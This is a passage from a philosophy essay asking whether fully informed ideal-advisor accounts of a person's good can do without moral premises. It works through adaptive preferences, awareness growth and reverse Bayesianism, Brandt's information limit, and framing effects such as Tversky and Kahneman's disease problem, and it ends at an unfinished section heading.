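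Some apparently deformed desires may not exist at all. Harriet Baber argues that Jayamma has merely settled for second best and would take a raise if anyone offered her one. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. On Baber's reading, she preferred a bundle that contained abuse, a home and basic necessities to the other bundles she could get, but never preferred the abuse itself. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reason, Value, and Respect*, Bernard and Jan Boxill are also suspicious of Hill's examples. They contend that, whatever Hill stipulates, we naturally understand his characters as feigning servility to cope with domination. If so, these people already want something better. They need better options, or news of options they have overlooked, and their advisors can wish them a better life without any added belief in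 equal worth. Baber rightly treats how many women are like this as an empirical question, since a woman's behaviour alone does not reveal her preferences.

A desire formed under oppression may survive the correction of every factual mistake. Donald Bruckner (2009) defends many adaptive preferences as rational. In his example, Veronica, a talented tennis player, hopes to reach the Olympics, realizes she never will, and comes to prefer being a local star. Bruckner thinks it doesn't matter if this change happens without her noticing, as long as she would endorse the new preference on reflection, in response to her real options and not to false beliefs about them. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) also argues that an objectionable origin does not by itself make a desire defective. If a manipulative advertisement leads a man to buy a gadget that goes on pleasing him, Heathwood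 says he is better off. Satisfying a desire can still be bad for someone overall if it frustrates her other desires, as when a thirsty person drinks from a polluted river and falls ill. This would explain why deference is bad for a wife who defers at the expense of ambitions she still has, but the wife in Hill's example has hardly any.

I find it difficult to dismiss this defence, because a theory that respects people's own attitudes has to respect some that the theorist dislikes.

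But Bruckner concedes to Nussbaum that some moral and political conditions interfere with people's ability to reject their limited desires. On his view, an adaptive preference therefore counts as the agent's own only if certain moral conditions hold, such as those in Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which would guarantee every citizen certain liberties and opportunities. Superson requires the agent to appreciate her equal worth, and Bruckner requires society to provide something like equal worth, so both need a moral premise in addition to the facts.

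On Garnett's account, the wish can be the wife's own and still have something wrong with it. He argues that she may choose a deferential marriage quite autonomously, but that the life she chooses has less autonomy in it, because someone else's desires determine so much of what she does. This description seems right, but it gives her advisor a reason to wish for something else only if the advisor cares about running her own life, and the deferential wife may not care about that.

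### Giving her a concept instead

Perhaps her advisor could be given new concepts without being told that she has equal worth. "Unpaid care work" is a fairly neutral one. It groups cooking, nursing and looking after children at home with the same tasks when people do them for wages. A wife who defers because she thinks her husband supports her and she contributes nothing would see that she contributes a lot, and she might stop feeling indebted. But the wife in Hill's example doesn't defer to repay a debt, so learning how much unpaid work she does might simply make her prouder of it.

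The concept of practical deference, as Garnett defines it, has a better chance of changing her wish. It describes a way of treating someone's desires and does not include a reproach. With it, she could distinguish doing what her husband wants from doing what is good for him. She may never have done so, since she loves him and serves him at the same time. Marilyn Friedman criticizes the wife for taking his wishes and whims as given and never assessing them by principles of her own. Suppose he wants to drink every evening, and she pours. Once she can tell deference from love, her love gives her a reason to stop pouring. Her wish would change because of a value she already has, without anyone telling her that she is his equal. But the change might be limited, since she could refuse him whatever harms him and still count her own friendships as nothing.

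The same concept could also strengthen her wish to defer. On Andrea Westlund's test of autonomy, a person must be ready to answer for her commitments when someone questions them. The Deferential Wife fails because, when pressed, she gives no real justification for ranking her husband's preferences above her own. A committed anti-feminist passes if she engages with the question and cites the Bible in reply. If the wife learned to recognize her deference and to ask what justifies it, she might give it up, or she might come to defend it as the anti-feminist does.

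"Servility" would probably change more, but it is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. In Hill's sense, servility is a failure to understand or value one's own rights. To judge her own conduct servile in this sense, the wife must accept that she has rights and is neglecting them, which is most of Superson's condition. Unless she can accept the description without the reproach, an advisor who is given this concept and applies it to her also acquires a belief in her equal worth.

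## Does a complete set of facts already include the concepts needed to state them?

A defender of full information may reject the contrast between adding facts and adding concepts. Railton's advisor knows every fact about the clerk. One of these facts is that her supervisor is harassing her, and surely nobody can know this without knowing what harassment is. If so, the concept comes with the facts, and the knowledge clause needs no addition. Whether this argument works depends on what a person knows when she knows a fact. Philosophers call what she knows a proposition, and they disagree about how finely to distinguish propositions.

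### Two views of what a person knows

A coarse-grained view of propositions, common in decision theory, starts from possible worlds, which are ways things might be, specified in every detail. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that the supervisor moved the clerk to worse shifts is the set of all worlds in which he did so. Someone who learns it rules out the worlds in which he did not. Someone with full information has ruled out every world but the actual one.

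On this view, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in the same worlds. "He is sexually harassing her" and an accurate twenty-word description of the same conduct express the same proposition, so someone who moves from the description to the concept rules out no world and gains no information. But she does gain what de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, calls discernment. She can now distinguish worlds she previously lumped together, because she sees that some of them have a feature the others lack.

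On this view, the defender of full information is right, but only in a weak sense of "knowing". The advisor counts as knowing that the supervisor is harassing the clerk merely because he has excluded every world in which this is false. He could know it in this sense and still think of the supervisor's behavior as flirting, while a second advisor with exactly the same information might think of it as harassment. The two may well want different things for the clerk, and a clause that mentions only information gives us no basis for choosing between them.

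De Canson also mentions a difficulty known as Frege's puzzle. The writer bell hooks was born Gloria Jean Watkins. A reader who doesn't know this can wonder which of the two wrote a certain book, although no possible world contains a book by one and not the other. The reader may also want to meet bell hooks but have no interest in meeting Gloria Jean Watkins. The reader needs to learn that they are the same woman, but this is true in every possible world, so on the coarse-grained view it is not information. What people want evidently depends on how they think of things as well as on which world they believe they are in.

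A fine-grained view avoids this by treating propositions as built from concepts, as sentences are built from words. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes thoughts this way. Someone who wonders what sport to play this week combines her concept of sport with others to form the thought. If propositions have the same structure, the proposition about harassment differs from the one the long description expresses, and nobody can grasp the first without the concept of harassment.

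Full information then includes far more than the concept of harassment. To know a truth, the advisor must grasp it, which requires having every concept in it. Every concept also occurs in some truth, since even if nothing falls under a concept, it is true that nothing does. So an advisor who knows all truths has all concepts. Let a "blurk" be either a remark made on a Tuesday or a touch from someone born in Ohio. There is a true answer to how many blurks the clerk suffered last year, and her advisor knows it.

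Concepts like this one are useless but probably harmless, while others have uses and can do harm. If "insubordination" means refusing what a superior asks, it is true that the clerk was insubordinate when she objected to her supervisor's touching her. Her advisor knows this as surely as he knows that the supervisor harassed her. He also has the concept "golden boy" and the concepts of every moral code that anyone has held or could invent. Shea's distinction between a concept and the information a person stores with it may help, because the advisor could then have the concept "golden boy" without the belief that golden boys don't commit rape. But Shea also observes that people use only a small part of what they have stored on any occasion, depending on the context. An advisor with every concept still has to choose which ones to use in thinking about the clerk, and the clause does not specify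 them.

If the advisor is limited to truths the clerk can already state, he can again only recommend a thicker skin. One could instead limit him to worthwhile concepts, perhaps using the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo's measure of a concept's epistemic value, but this adds a standard for choosing concepts to a clause that was supposed to mention only knowledge.

So on the fine-grained view, the defender is right that complete knowledge includes the concept of harassment. But it includes that concept only as a complete dictionary does, alongside all the others, and what the advisor wants for the clerk depends on which concepts he uses.

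### Refinement, expansion and the old ratios

Economists and philosophers have studied more formally how a person's beliefs should change when she acquires a new concept. They mostly use Bayesian models, in which a person has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each proposition she considers. When she learns that a proposition A is true, her new credence in any other proposition B should equal her old credence in B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). This rule doesn't apply when she considers A for the first time, because the formula needs a prior credence in A and she had none. Steele and Stefánsson describe such "awareness growth" as a change in the space of possibilities itself.

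They illustrate two kinds with a trip to the cinema. You know that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. In refinement, you realize that the language might be easy or hard to follow, so each possibility splits in two and you have eight. In expansion, you realize instead that the film might be a drama, so the four old possibilities stay whole and you add two more, a French drama and a German drama.

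The clerk could acquire the concept of harassment either way. If she had thought only of "trouble at work", the concept refines this possibility by dividing it. If she had thought that a man who behaves like her supervisor must be either flirting or joking, the concept expands her list of possibilities. De Canson denies that this difference is deep. She thinks a rational person always leaves room for "something else", so an apparently new possibility is really a part of this remainder that the person can now pick out. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) similarly treats expansion as the division of an event that contains whatever the person does not yet understand. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that someone can properly entertain a remainder whose contents she can't specify.

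The best-known rule for both kinds comes from *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013). It requires a person to keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she thought one event twice as likely as another before her awareness grew, she should still think so afterwards. If new possibilities need some probability, she takes it from the old ones in proportion. The rule is named for reversing the usual Bayesian process, in which evidence eliminates possibilities and their probability goes to the remaining ones in proportion.

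In Karni and Vierø's model, a state of the world assigns one consequence to each available act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine, while adding a third act instead gives eight, because it splits each of the original four in two. Karni and Vierø give syphilis as an example of a new consequence, since Europeans had long known that sex could transmit disease but had never considered this particular disease. The model fits the clerk's case less well. She may discover a new act, such as making a joint complaint with her colleagues, but the concept of harassment mainly gives her a new description of a consequence that was always there.

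Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now find an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship than you did before, so the ratio has changed without any irrationality on your part. Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example for refinement. Once you have thought of the distinction between easy and hard language, you recall that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and expect a film in easy language. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, you also become more confident that the film is a thriller. In both cases the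 new possibility gives you evidence about possibilities you had already considered.

Defenders of the rule can reply that in these examples your awareness first grows, which leaves the ratios alone, and you then learn something in the ordinary way, which changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* models such mixtures, in which someone follows the rule although her reported beliefs also reflect ordinary updating. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He separates revising what a person is aware of from extending her beliefs to it, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the first before they can state a rule for the second. Steele and Stefánsson consider the division into growth and learning artificial, because only the new idea itself prompts the supposed second step. I think they are right that the rule can't determine what an actual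 person should believe once she has taken in a new concept. But everyone in this dispute is concerned with people who are uncertain, and Railton's advisor has no uncertainty.

### A new concept with numbers

Suppose the clerk is considering a post in another department. She gives "trouble at work" a probability of 0.6 and "no trouble" a probability of 0.4. Then she learns the concept of harassment, and "trouble at work" divides into "harassment", with probability x, and "personal friction", with probability 0.6 − x. For simplicity, assume that any trouble would be exactly one of these.

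Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, which is 1.5. This rule does not determine x, which could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The first two rows below are both consistent with the rule, but in one she should worry mainly about harassment and in the other about quarrels. In the third row, she breaks the rule in the way that Steele and Stefánsson allow. Once she has the concept, she recalls that several women left that department without explanation, and her credence in trouble of any kind rises to 0.75.

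| | Harassment | Personal friction | No trouble | Trouble divided by no trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low x | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| High x | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The concept makes old evidence relevant | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3 |

Expansion leaves a similar gap. Suppose she had thought friction was the only possible kind of trouble and given it probability 0.6. She now adds harassment, with probability 0.3. The rule divides the remaining 0.7 in the old ratio, so friction gets 0.42 and no trouble gets 0.28, but it doesn't determine the 0.3. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify prior probabilities either.

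Full information would close this gap. If the clerk knew everything about the department and the people in it, she would know how the post would turn out. She would assign harassment a probability of 1 if it was going to happen and 0 if not. If the future is partly a matter of chance, she would know the true chances. Either way, she would no longer use her original 0.6 or x, so the dispute about the ratio would no longer matter.

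She still has to decide how bad harassment is. Suppose that x is 0.2 in the uncertain case, so that friction has a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that staying where she is has a value of 0, a post without trouble 10, and a post with friction −4. If she thinks harassment is no worse than friction, the expected value of the new post is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−4) + 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, and she should take it. If she rates harassment at −30, the expected value with the same probabilities is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.4 × (−4) + 0.4 × 10 = −3.6, and she should stay. With full information, her decision would depend even more directly on her rating. If she knew that the supervisor in the new department would harass her, she would only have to compare that with staying.

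Her earlier attitudes may not supply this rating. Suppose she used to rate trouble as a whole at −10. If she keeps −10 as the probability-weighted average of harassment and friction, she could rate both at −10, or she could rate harassment at −22 and friction at −4. She might also give up the −10, since she chose it before she could tell the two kinds of trouble apart. Karni and Vierø assume that a person's ranking of the old consequences, and of gambles on them, stays the same when she discovers new ones. They leave open where a new consequence ranks. Even their assumption seems doubtful here, because learning the concept of harassment may lead her to think worse of resigning quietly, which was already one of her options.

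### What full information leaves open

When a fully informed advisor gains a new concept, then, he still has to decide how much he cares about what it describes, but not how likely it is. He knows what will happen to the clerk under any description he chooses, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much to mind that it is harassment. This assumes that the facts settle what counts as harassment, which they may not in borderline cases or if the concept includes a judgement that the conduct is wrong. Even then, an advisor who already knows everything that was said and done would be deciding where to draw the line or whether the conduct was wrong, not estimating a probability.

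A decision theorist might object that no question about desire is left open either. If the advisor has a preference between every pair of fully specified possible worlds, then he already has an attitude to each world in which the clerk suffers harassment. A new concept groups some of these worlds together without changing their values. This is mathematically correct, but people do not start with preferences between complete worlds. They care about features of worlds, such as being safe at work or getting on with their colleagues, and they need concepts to pick these features out. Steele and Stefánsson complain that modelling a person with possible worlds assumes that she grasps all the possibilities. The decision theorist also assumes that she has a view about the value of every one of them. If an idealization gives the advisor such views by extending the clerk's actual concerns, the views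 he ends up with depend on the concepts he uses to consider the worlds.

A later paper by Steele and Stefánsson (2022), *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, discusses how someone might value an outcome she can't yet describe. It responds to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that people cannot choose rationally whether to become parents if they care about what it would feel like, because only parents can know this. Steele and Stefánsson see someone facing this choice as expecting her awareness to grow. They note that her preferences may already reveal how she values the situations she can't specify. If she would prefer to have a child in every situation she can specify, yet on balance prefers not to, she must think badly of the others. But she can't work out from this how she ought to value them.

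They advise her to defer to someone exactly like her but more aware. In the simplest case, she expects only her values to change, not her probabilities for the events she already distinguishes. The value she gives an outcome now should then be the average of the values she might later give it, weighted by how likely she is to adopt each one. Suppose the clerk has heard that she doesn't yet understand something about her situation. She thinks there is a 0.75 chance that a more aware version of her would rate it at −30 and a 0.25 chance that she would rate it at −4. Her value for it now should be 0.75 × (−30) + 0.25 × (−4) = −23.5.

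This more aware self closely resembles an ideal advisor, and the advice sounds sensible for someone who is uncertain about what she would come to think. It doesn't help the advisor himself, who already has the greater awareness and has nobody more aware to consult. Steele and Stefánsson also require that the person not change in any other way that would make her less enlightened. In the clerk's case, it is hard to say whether her new indignation at her supervisor is part of understanding the concept or a further change in her, and the principle works only if someone can tell which it is.

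### The consequences of Brandt's limit

Brandt limits the information in his test to the accepted science of the day, rather than full information. Under that limit, Carmita Wood would not have had the concept of sexual harassment in 1974, but a woman in the same position twenty years later could have. If the concept would change what they want, Wood's desire to keep quiet could count as rational under Brandt's test and the other woman's as irrational, even though both had worked for the same kind of man and started with the same desires.

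Brandt's limit on facts has similar results. On his account, a patient's desire for a drug is rational before anyone discovers that the drug damages the liver, and becomes irrational once the discovery is accepted science. This is tolerable if "rational" means that the patient made no mistake she could have avoided. It is much less plausible as an account of what was good for her, because the drug was damaging her liver all along. Wood was missing something in 1974, just as the patient was, if the new concept would have helped her see what the professor was doing. That is harder to say if the concept would only have given her a different attitude.

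Because Brandt's limit allows ignorance, a person's probability estimates also matter, which they would not under full information. Lacking a concept can distort even the estimates she is able to make. Without the concept of harassment, the clerk would have kept her credence in trouble at 0.6 when her own evidence supported 0.75. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point with nineteenth-century physicists, who had views about what speed of light a moving observer would measure but had not thought of special relativity, which bore directly on the question. Even with the best science of their time, which Brandt's clause would give them, those physicists would still have the wrong expectations about light.

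De Canson's work suggests that someone in Wood's position could have done a little better, even under Brandt's clause. She argues that people can have good evidence for "something else" without knowing what it is. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. He can think only of novels and poetry, but he has reason to expect that the book is neither. Wood had similar evidence because, as Fricker describes it, she sensed that the available descriptions were inadequate. If she had reflected on this, she might have concluded that her experience was probably something she had no name for, and wanted to talk to other women about it. Brandt's clause doesn't rule out this reasoning, although it gives her no idea of what she would find.

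The limit can be defended. Brandt wanted a procedure that a living person could at least approximate, and nobody can confront a desire with concepts that do not exist. Without some limit, the clause would also cover concepts that people will form in a thousand years and concepts that nobody will ever form. Steele and Stefánsson suspect that a complete set of possibilities may not be a coherent notion. If they are right, a theory that gives the advisor every concept may not describe anyone. Brandt's limit avoids this problem. He could move the date forward and judge Wood's desires by today's science, but then what was rational for her in 1974 would keep changing as later scientists adopted new concepts.

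The limit withholds later concepts and also supplies the ones that scientists accept at the time, some of which are bad. Edmund White's narrator grew up in the 1950s, when American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, as they did until 1973. Brandt excluded evaluative language from his procedure, but a diagnosis in a medical manual does not look evaluative to those who accept it. The procedure would therefore have required the boy to confront his desire for men, repeatedly and vividly, with the information that it was a symptom.

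## Can two people who know the same facts want different things because they frame them differently?

Under Brandt's procedure, White's narrator would have pictured his desires as symptoms, because he had that concept from the science of the 1950s. Better science would have solved this problem, but it would not have solved the one that the philosopher David Velleman raised in 1988. Velleman argues that people can represent the same fact in different ways, and that their desires can depend on which representation they use. He objects that Brandt's demand for vividness does not determine which one to use.

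Suppose the clerk knows that she would lose three months' pay if she complained about her supervisor. She can picture herself at the kitchen table with bills she cannot pay. She can also picture a forty-year career, in which the lost pay is less than one per cent of her earnings. Both pictures are accurate, and she can make both as vivid as she likes. She will probably want to keep quiet when she pictures the bills, but she may want to complain when she pictures her whole career.

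As Velleman reports Brandt's rule, information counts only if it affects particular desires through its content. This would exclude a general gloom that comes from dwelling on anything for too long. But if the clerk's two pictures have the same content, their different effects must come from something else, and the rule gives her no reason to use one over the other. Brandt could reply that the contents differ, since one picture is about bills and the other about a career, and that she should confront both. He would then have to say how often she should picture each and which should come last, because a procedure that works by repetition may favour whatever she repeats most.

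### Appreciating a life from the inside

Rosati's objection concerns larger choices. It begins with people who must choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, and who would become different people depending on their choice.

In his review of Rosati's article, Norlin explains her argument with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her ideal advisor has to feel some of what they feel. But if the woman lacks empathy, an empathetic advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of her wants her to. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the advisor's wishes may not.

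Rosati then questions whether such an advisor makes sense. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one flavour doesn't change a person's tastes. But a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" has to decide which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. The obtuse woman may see her remarks as honest while her sympathetic counterpart sees them as cruel, even though they agree about what she said and which friends stopped calling. Rosati argues that an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

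Norlin replies that she shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficulties, not that he is impossible, and the difficulties may only reflect the limits of our imagination. Sobel had already considered how to construct such an advisor in a 1994 article. If the advisor lives each possible life in turn and remembers the earlier ones, he cannot experience an Amish life the way an Amish person who knows little of the alternatives does. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he must compare them once his memories return, and he will need some outlook from which to do so.

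Norlin's objection is fair, but Rosati's point is a problem for the knowledge clause even if the advisor is possible. If someone could appreciate both lives and still have a settled personality, there could be many such people, some warmer and some cooler, and "fully informed" would describe them all equally well. Norlin also suggests a more modest standard that he thinks Rosati might accept, on which the advisor knows only what the person can know. The obtuse woman would then not be given an advisor whose sympathy she could never share. The standard would help less with the clerk, who can see her supervisor either as a boor or as a bully.

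### Orwell and the running soldier

The people Rosati describes differ in character, but one person's desires can also change within a few seconds. George Orwell, who fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War, described going out one morning to snipe at the Fascist trenches. A soldier jumped out and ran along the top of the trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He explained that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow creature".

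The philosopher Frederic Schick uses this case to argue that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain what people do. Orwell still believed the man was an enemy soldier and still wanted to defeat Fascism. On Schick's account, Orwell's understanding of firing changed. He had thought of it as shooting a Fascist, and now he thought of it as shooting someone like himself.

Orwell did learn a fact, that this soldier was running with his trousers in his hands. He may have inferred that the man could not fire a rifle at that moment. But snipers routinely shoot at men who are not threatening them, so this can hardly explain why he held back. He said the trousers were only part of his reason, and he also mentioned that he was a poor shot and wanted to get back to his own trench. As far as the trousers mattered, they seem to have reminded him of something he had always known, that the men in the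 other trench were human beings.

A follower of Brandt might say that Orwell had known this dully and now knew it vividly. If so, his reluctance to shoot came from better information in Brandt's sense. But a comrade beside him could have pictured just as vividly what the soldier would do once he had fastened his belt and picked up his rifle. With full information, both men would know whom the soldier was going to kill, and this might well bring them to agree. If they still disagreed, both would know that he was a Fascist soldier and a fellow creature, and no further fact about him would determine which description should guide them, unless frames can themselves be true or false.

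### The disease problem

Schick's example depends on one man's memory of his own motives, but psychologists have produced similar differences under controlled conditions. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read how many people would be saved, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

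| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 of them means 400 die, so the two certain programmes are the same, and so are the two gambles. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200.

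Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by supposing that people think of outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life makes a little less difference to them than the one before. As a rough illustration, let the value of a number of lives be its square root, positive if they are saved and negative if they are lost. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and looks better than the gamble, which is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. When they are described as deaths, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, and looks worse than the gamble, which is worth 2/3 × −√600, or about −16.3. Changing the description from lives saved to deaths moves the starting point from "everyone dies" to "everyone lives", which is enough to reverse the choice.

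The result has held up well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the same effect at roughly half its original size.

Researchers disagree, however, about whether the two groups had the same facts. David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", in which case the certain programme might save more, while "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 would. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording specified exact numbers. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect remained even when the wording was clarified in this way. If Mandel is right, at least part of the effect comes from people drawing different factual conclusions, and a facts-only clause could correct that part.

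Full information would usually remove the disease problem, because Railton's advisor would know how the gamble was going to turn out and could choose whichever programme saved more people. Brandt's advisor, who has only the accepted science of the day, would still face a one-in-three chance. The clerk's case is harder for both advisors, because the events she has to interpret have already happened and involve no gamble.

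### Whether framing effects are always mistakes

Railton requires his advisor to be free of cognitive error, so he can dismiss any framing effect that is an error. Many decision theorists think all framing effects are errors. They accept extensionality, the principle that if a person knows two descriptions refer to the same outcome, her preferences should not depend on which one is used. Ivanković, in *José Luis Bermúdez, Frame it again*, explains the worry about consistency behind this view. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If she does not, her preferences may run in a circle, and a trader can charge her a small fee for each exchange until she is back where she started with less money.

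Kahneman and Tversky later reported that people who had answered both versions of the disease problem were puzzled by their conflicting answers. They still felt drawn to the certain programme in one version and to the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent, so their answers didn't meet their own standards.

Even so, consistency is a weaker requirement than Railton needs. It rules out switching between the programmes when the wording changes, but leaves open which programme a person should keep. It also applies only within one person's preferences. If one advisor always thinks in terms of lives saved and another always thinks in terms of deaths, they will recommend different programmes, even if each has consistent preferences and knows every relevant fact.

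The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* that even one person can be subject to framing effects without making a mistake. He defends what he calls quasi-cyclical preferences, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different frames. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. But he also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, and he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering her.

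Each frame draws Agamemnon's attention to a real reason, and he would overlook something important if he kept to only one. Bermúdez thinks too much attention to easy cases has distorted people's understanding of framing. The disease problem is presumably one of these cases, since someone told that "200 people will be saved" could work out any reason given by "400 people will die".

Bermúdez's critics accept much of this description but deny that it shows a clash of preferences between whole outcomes. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, think he confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon ranks obedience above failure and failure above murder as aspects, and has yet to decide what he prefers overall. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022)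 similarly treats the rankings as preferences that hold other things being equal. Its author also suggests counting frames among the things people choose. Sacrificing Iphigenia as an act of obedience would then be a different option from sacrificing her as a murder, and the extensionality principle would still hold.

The critics' account is simpler, and it fits Agamemnon's indecision at least as well. But it doesn't help a facts-only clause. If he is torn between aspects of a single act, he has to decide how much each aspect matters, and he can know everything about the wind, the fleet and his daughter without knowing that. Likewise, the clerk can see that a complaint would be both disloyal and brave, but she still has to decide how much to care about loyalty and courage. If frames are part of what people choose, she also has to decide which way of seeing her conduct she wants to live with.

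### Replies open to an ideal-advisor theorist

The most natural reply is to let the advisor consider the facts under every frame. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999) describes how theorists reach this position in small steps. They start by correcting false beliefs and filling in missing facts. But people may need to experience opera before they want it, and they may need training before they can enjoy it. Someone may also be too shy to discover that he would love performing comedy. It then seems arbitrary to exclude ideologies, because the advisor might overlook a desire that the person would have acquired through conversion or consciousness-raising.

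Noggle sees no neutral way to choose among the desires the advisor would survey. He might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly. A belief is correct if it is true, but identifying the correct personality traits requires already having a view about what makes a life go well. Noggle thinks the most sensible rule would be to follow the strongest preferences, but this seems likely to favour fanatics. A person who could become a zealot would probably want the zealot's life more intensely as a zealot than she would want a moderate life as a moderate.

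Counting frames would work no better. Suppose the clerk's supervisor looks like a boor under one frame, which favors putting up with him, and a bully under another, which favors complaining. If each frame gets one vote, the result is a tie. But if someone splits the first frame into "he grew up among coarse people" and "he has no idea how he comes across", putting up with him wins two to one, even though nothing about the supervisor has changed.

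A person may also have little reason to care about the result. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says that someone who learns how an ideal observer's evaluations differ from his own may coherently answer "So what?" Treating the observer as a metaphor for a collection of corrected desires doesn't help, because those desires would still belong to imaginary people very different from the actual one. Loeb suggests that this difficulty keeps returning because full-information theories appeal to one intuition about knowledge and another about motivation, and no single theory can do justice to both. Adding frames could supply what a person might be missing, but the result is more likely to matter to her if she keeps her own.

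In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to keep the connection by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation. The tactless woman might lack empathy but want to be a kinder person, and then an empathetic advisor's advice would appeal to something she already cares about. This is a good answer when the person has such an ideal, but ideals also need interpreting. If the clerk's ideal is to be strong, she can see strength in enduring her supervisor or in standing up to him.

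Another reply is to keep only the desires that stay the same whichever frame the person uses. The ice-cream testers in Sobel's example might do something similar by varying the order of the flavours, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. If a preference reverses when the order does, it is due to the order and shouldn't be the basis for a theory of that person's good. This approach seems right for the disease problem, where people themselves don't want the wording to affect their choice.

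The test works less well for Orwell. He wanted to shoot the soldier as a Fascist and to spare him as a fellow creature, so neither desire survives the test and his advisor can't tell him what to do. Yet Orwell's second thoughts were not like the toothpaste case. The test also depends on which frames the theorist includes. If he includes every possible frame, almost no desire will survive, because someone who sees suffering as a test of character may even want her supervisor's abuse to continue. To include only reasonable frames, he needs a standard for reasonableness, which will decide much of what he hoped facts would decide.

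A theorist could instead accept that some questions about a person's good have no answer. If a fully informed woman would choose a religious life under one frame and a secular life under another, perhaps neither is better for her. This is quite plausible, since people don't expect a theory of baldness to set an exact limit on a bald man's hairs, and a theory of well-being may also leave some cases open. It would still give firm answers whenever the frames lead to the same choice. For example, Sobel's woman should not marry her high-school sweetheart, because the marriage will fail, and hardly any frame makes a failed marriage attractive.

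Indeterminacy is harder to accept in the clerk's case. Under one frame she should complain, under another she should grow a thicker skin, and most people would say that one of these really is better for her. They may be wrong. But a theorist who tells her that neither is better offers no guidance in the kind of case where people most need an advisor who understands more than they do. The theorist also still has to decide which frames count, because each additional frame can leave a previously answerable question without an answer.

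### Whether a facts-only clause can be neutral

The wording of a knowledge clause that mentions only facts doesn't favour any frame. But the advisor needs one, because he cannot form a wish about the clerk without treating some of those facts as more important than others. The obvious source is the clerk herself, since the idealization starts with her. If everyone in the office has taught her to see the supervisor as a man with bad manners, her advisor will probably start with that view too, and he may only learn much more about the man's manners.

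Keeping her own frame protects her from a designer's values, which is a serious reason to keep it. But it isn't neutral, because it favours whatever interpretation she happened to have when the idealization began. Wood's advisor might give different advice depending on whether he started from her outlook on the day before she met Farley's group or the day after, even if he knew the same facts on both days.

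If the designer chooses the frame instead, he gains considerable control over the result. Sobel defends full-information theorists against the charge of rigging their accounts by pointing out that it is hard to know what a highly idealized person would want, so anyone who wished to guarantee certain answers would be unlikely to choose this method. That defence is much weaker if the designer also decides how the advisor should look at the facts. Even if he can't predict what a fully informed clerk would want, he can make a fairly good guess about what she would want if she thought of her supervisor as a bully.

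## Can an interpretive concept or frame be true or false?

Whether concepts and frames are truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false, affects how we judge a designer who makes the clerk's advisor see her supervisor as a bully. The designer seems to impose his own view on her. But if the supervisor really is a bully, and seeing him as a boor is a mistake, the designer would only be correcting an error, like someone who tells Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond. An advisor who knew every truth would then not need the designer's help.

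### What people claim when they use a concept

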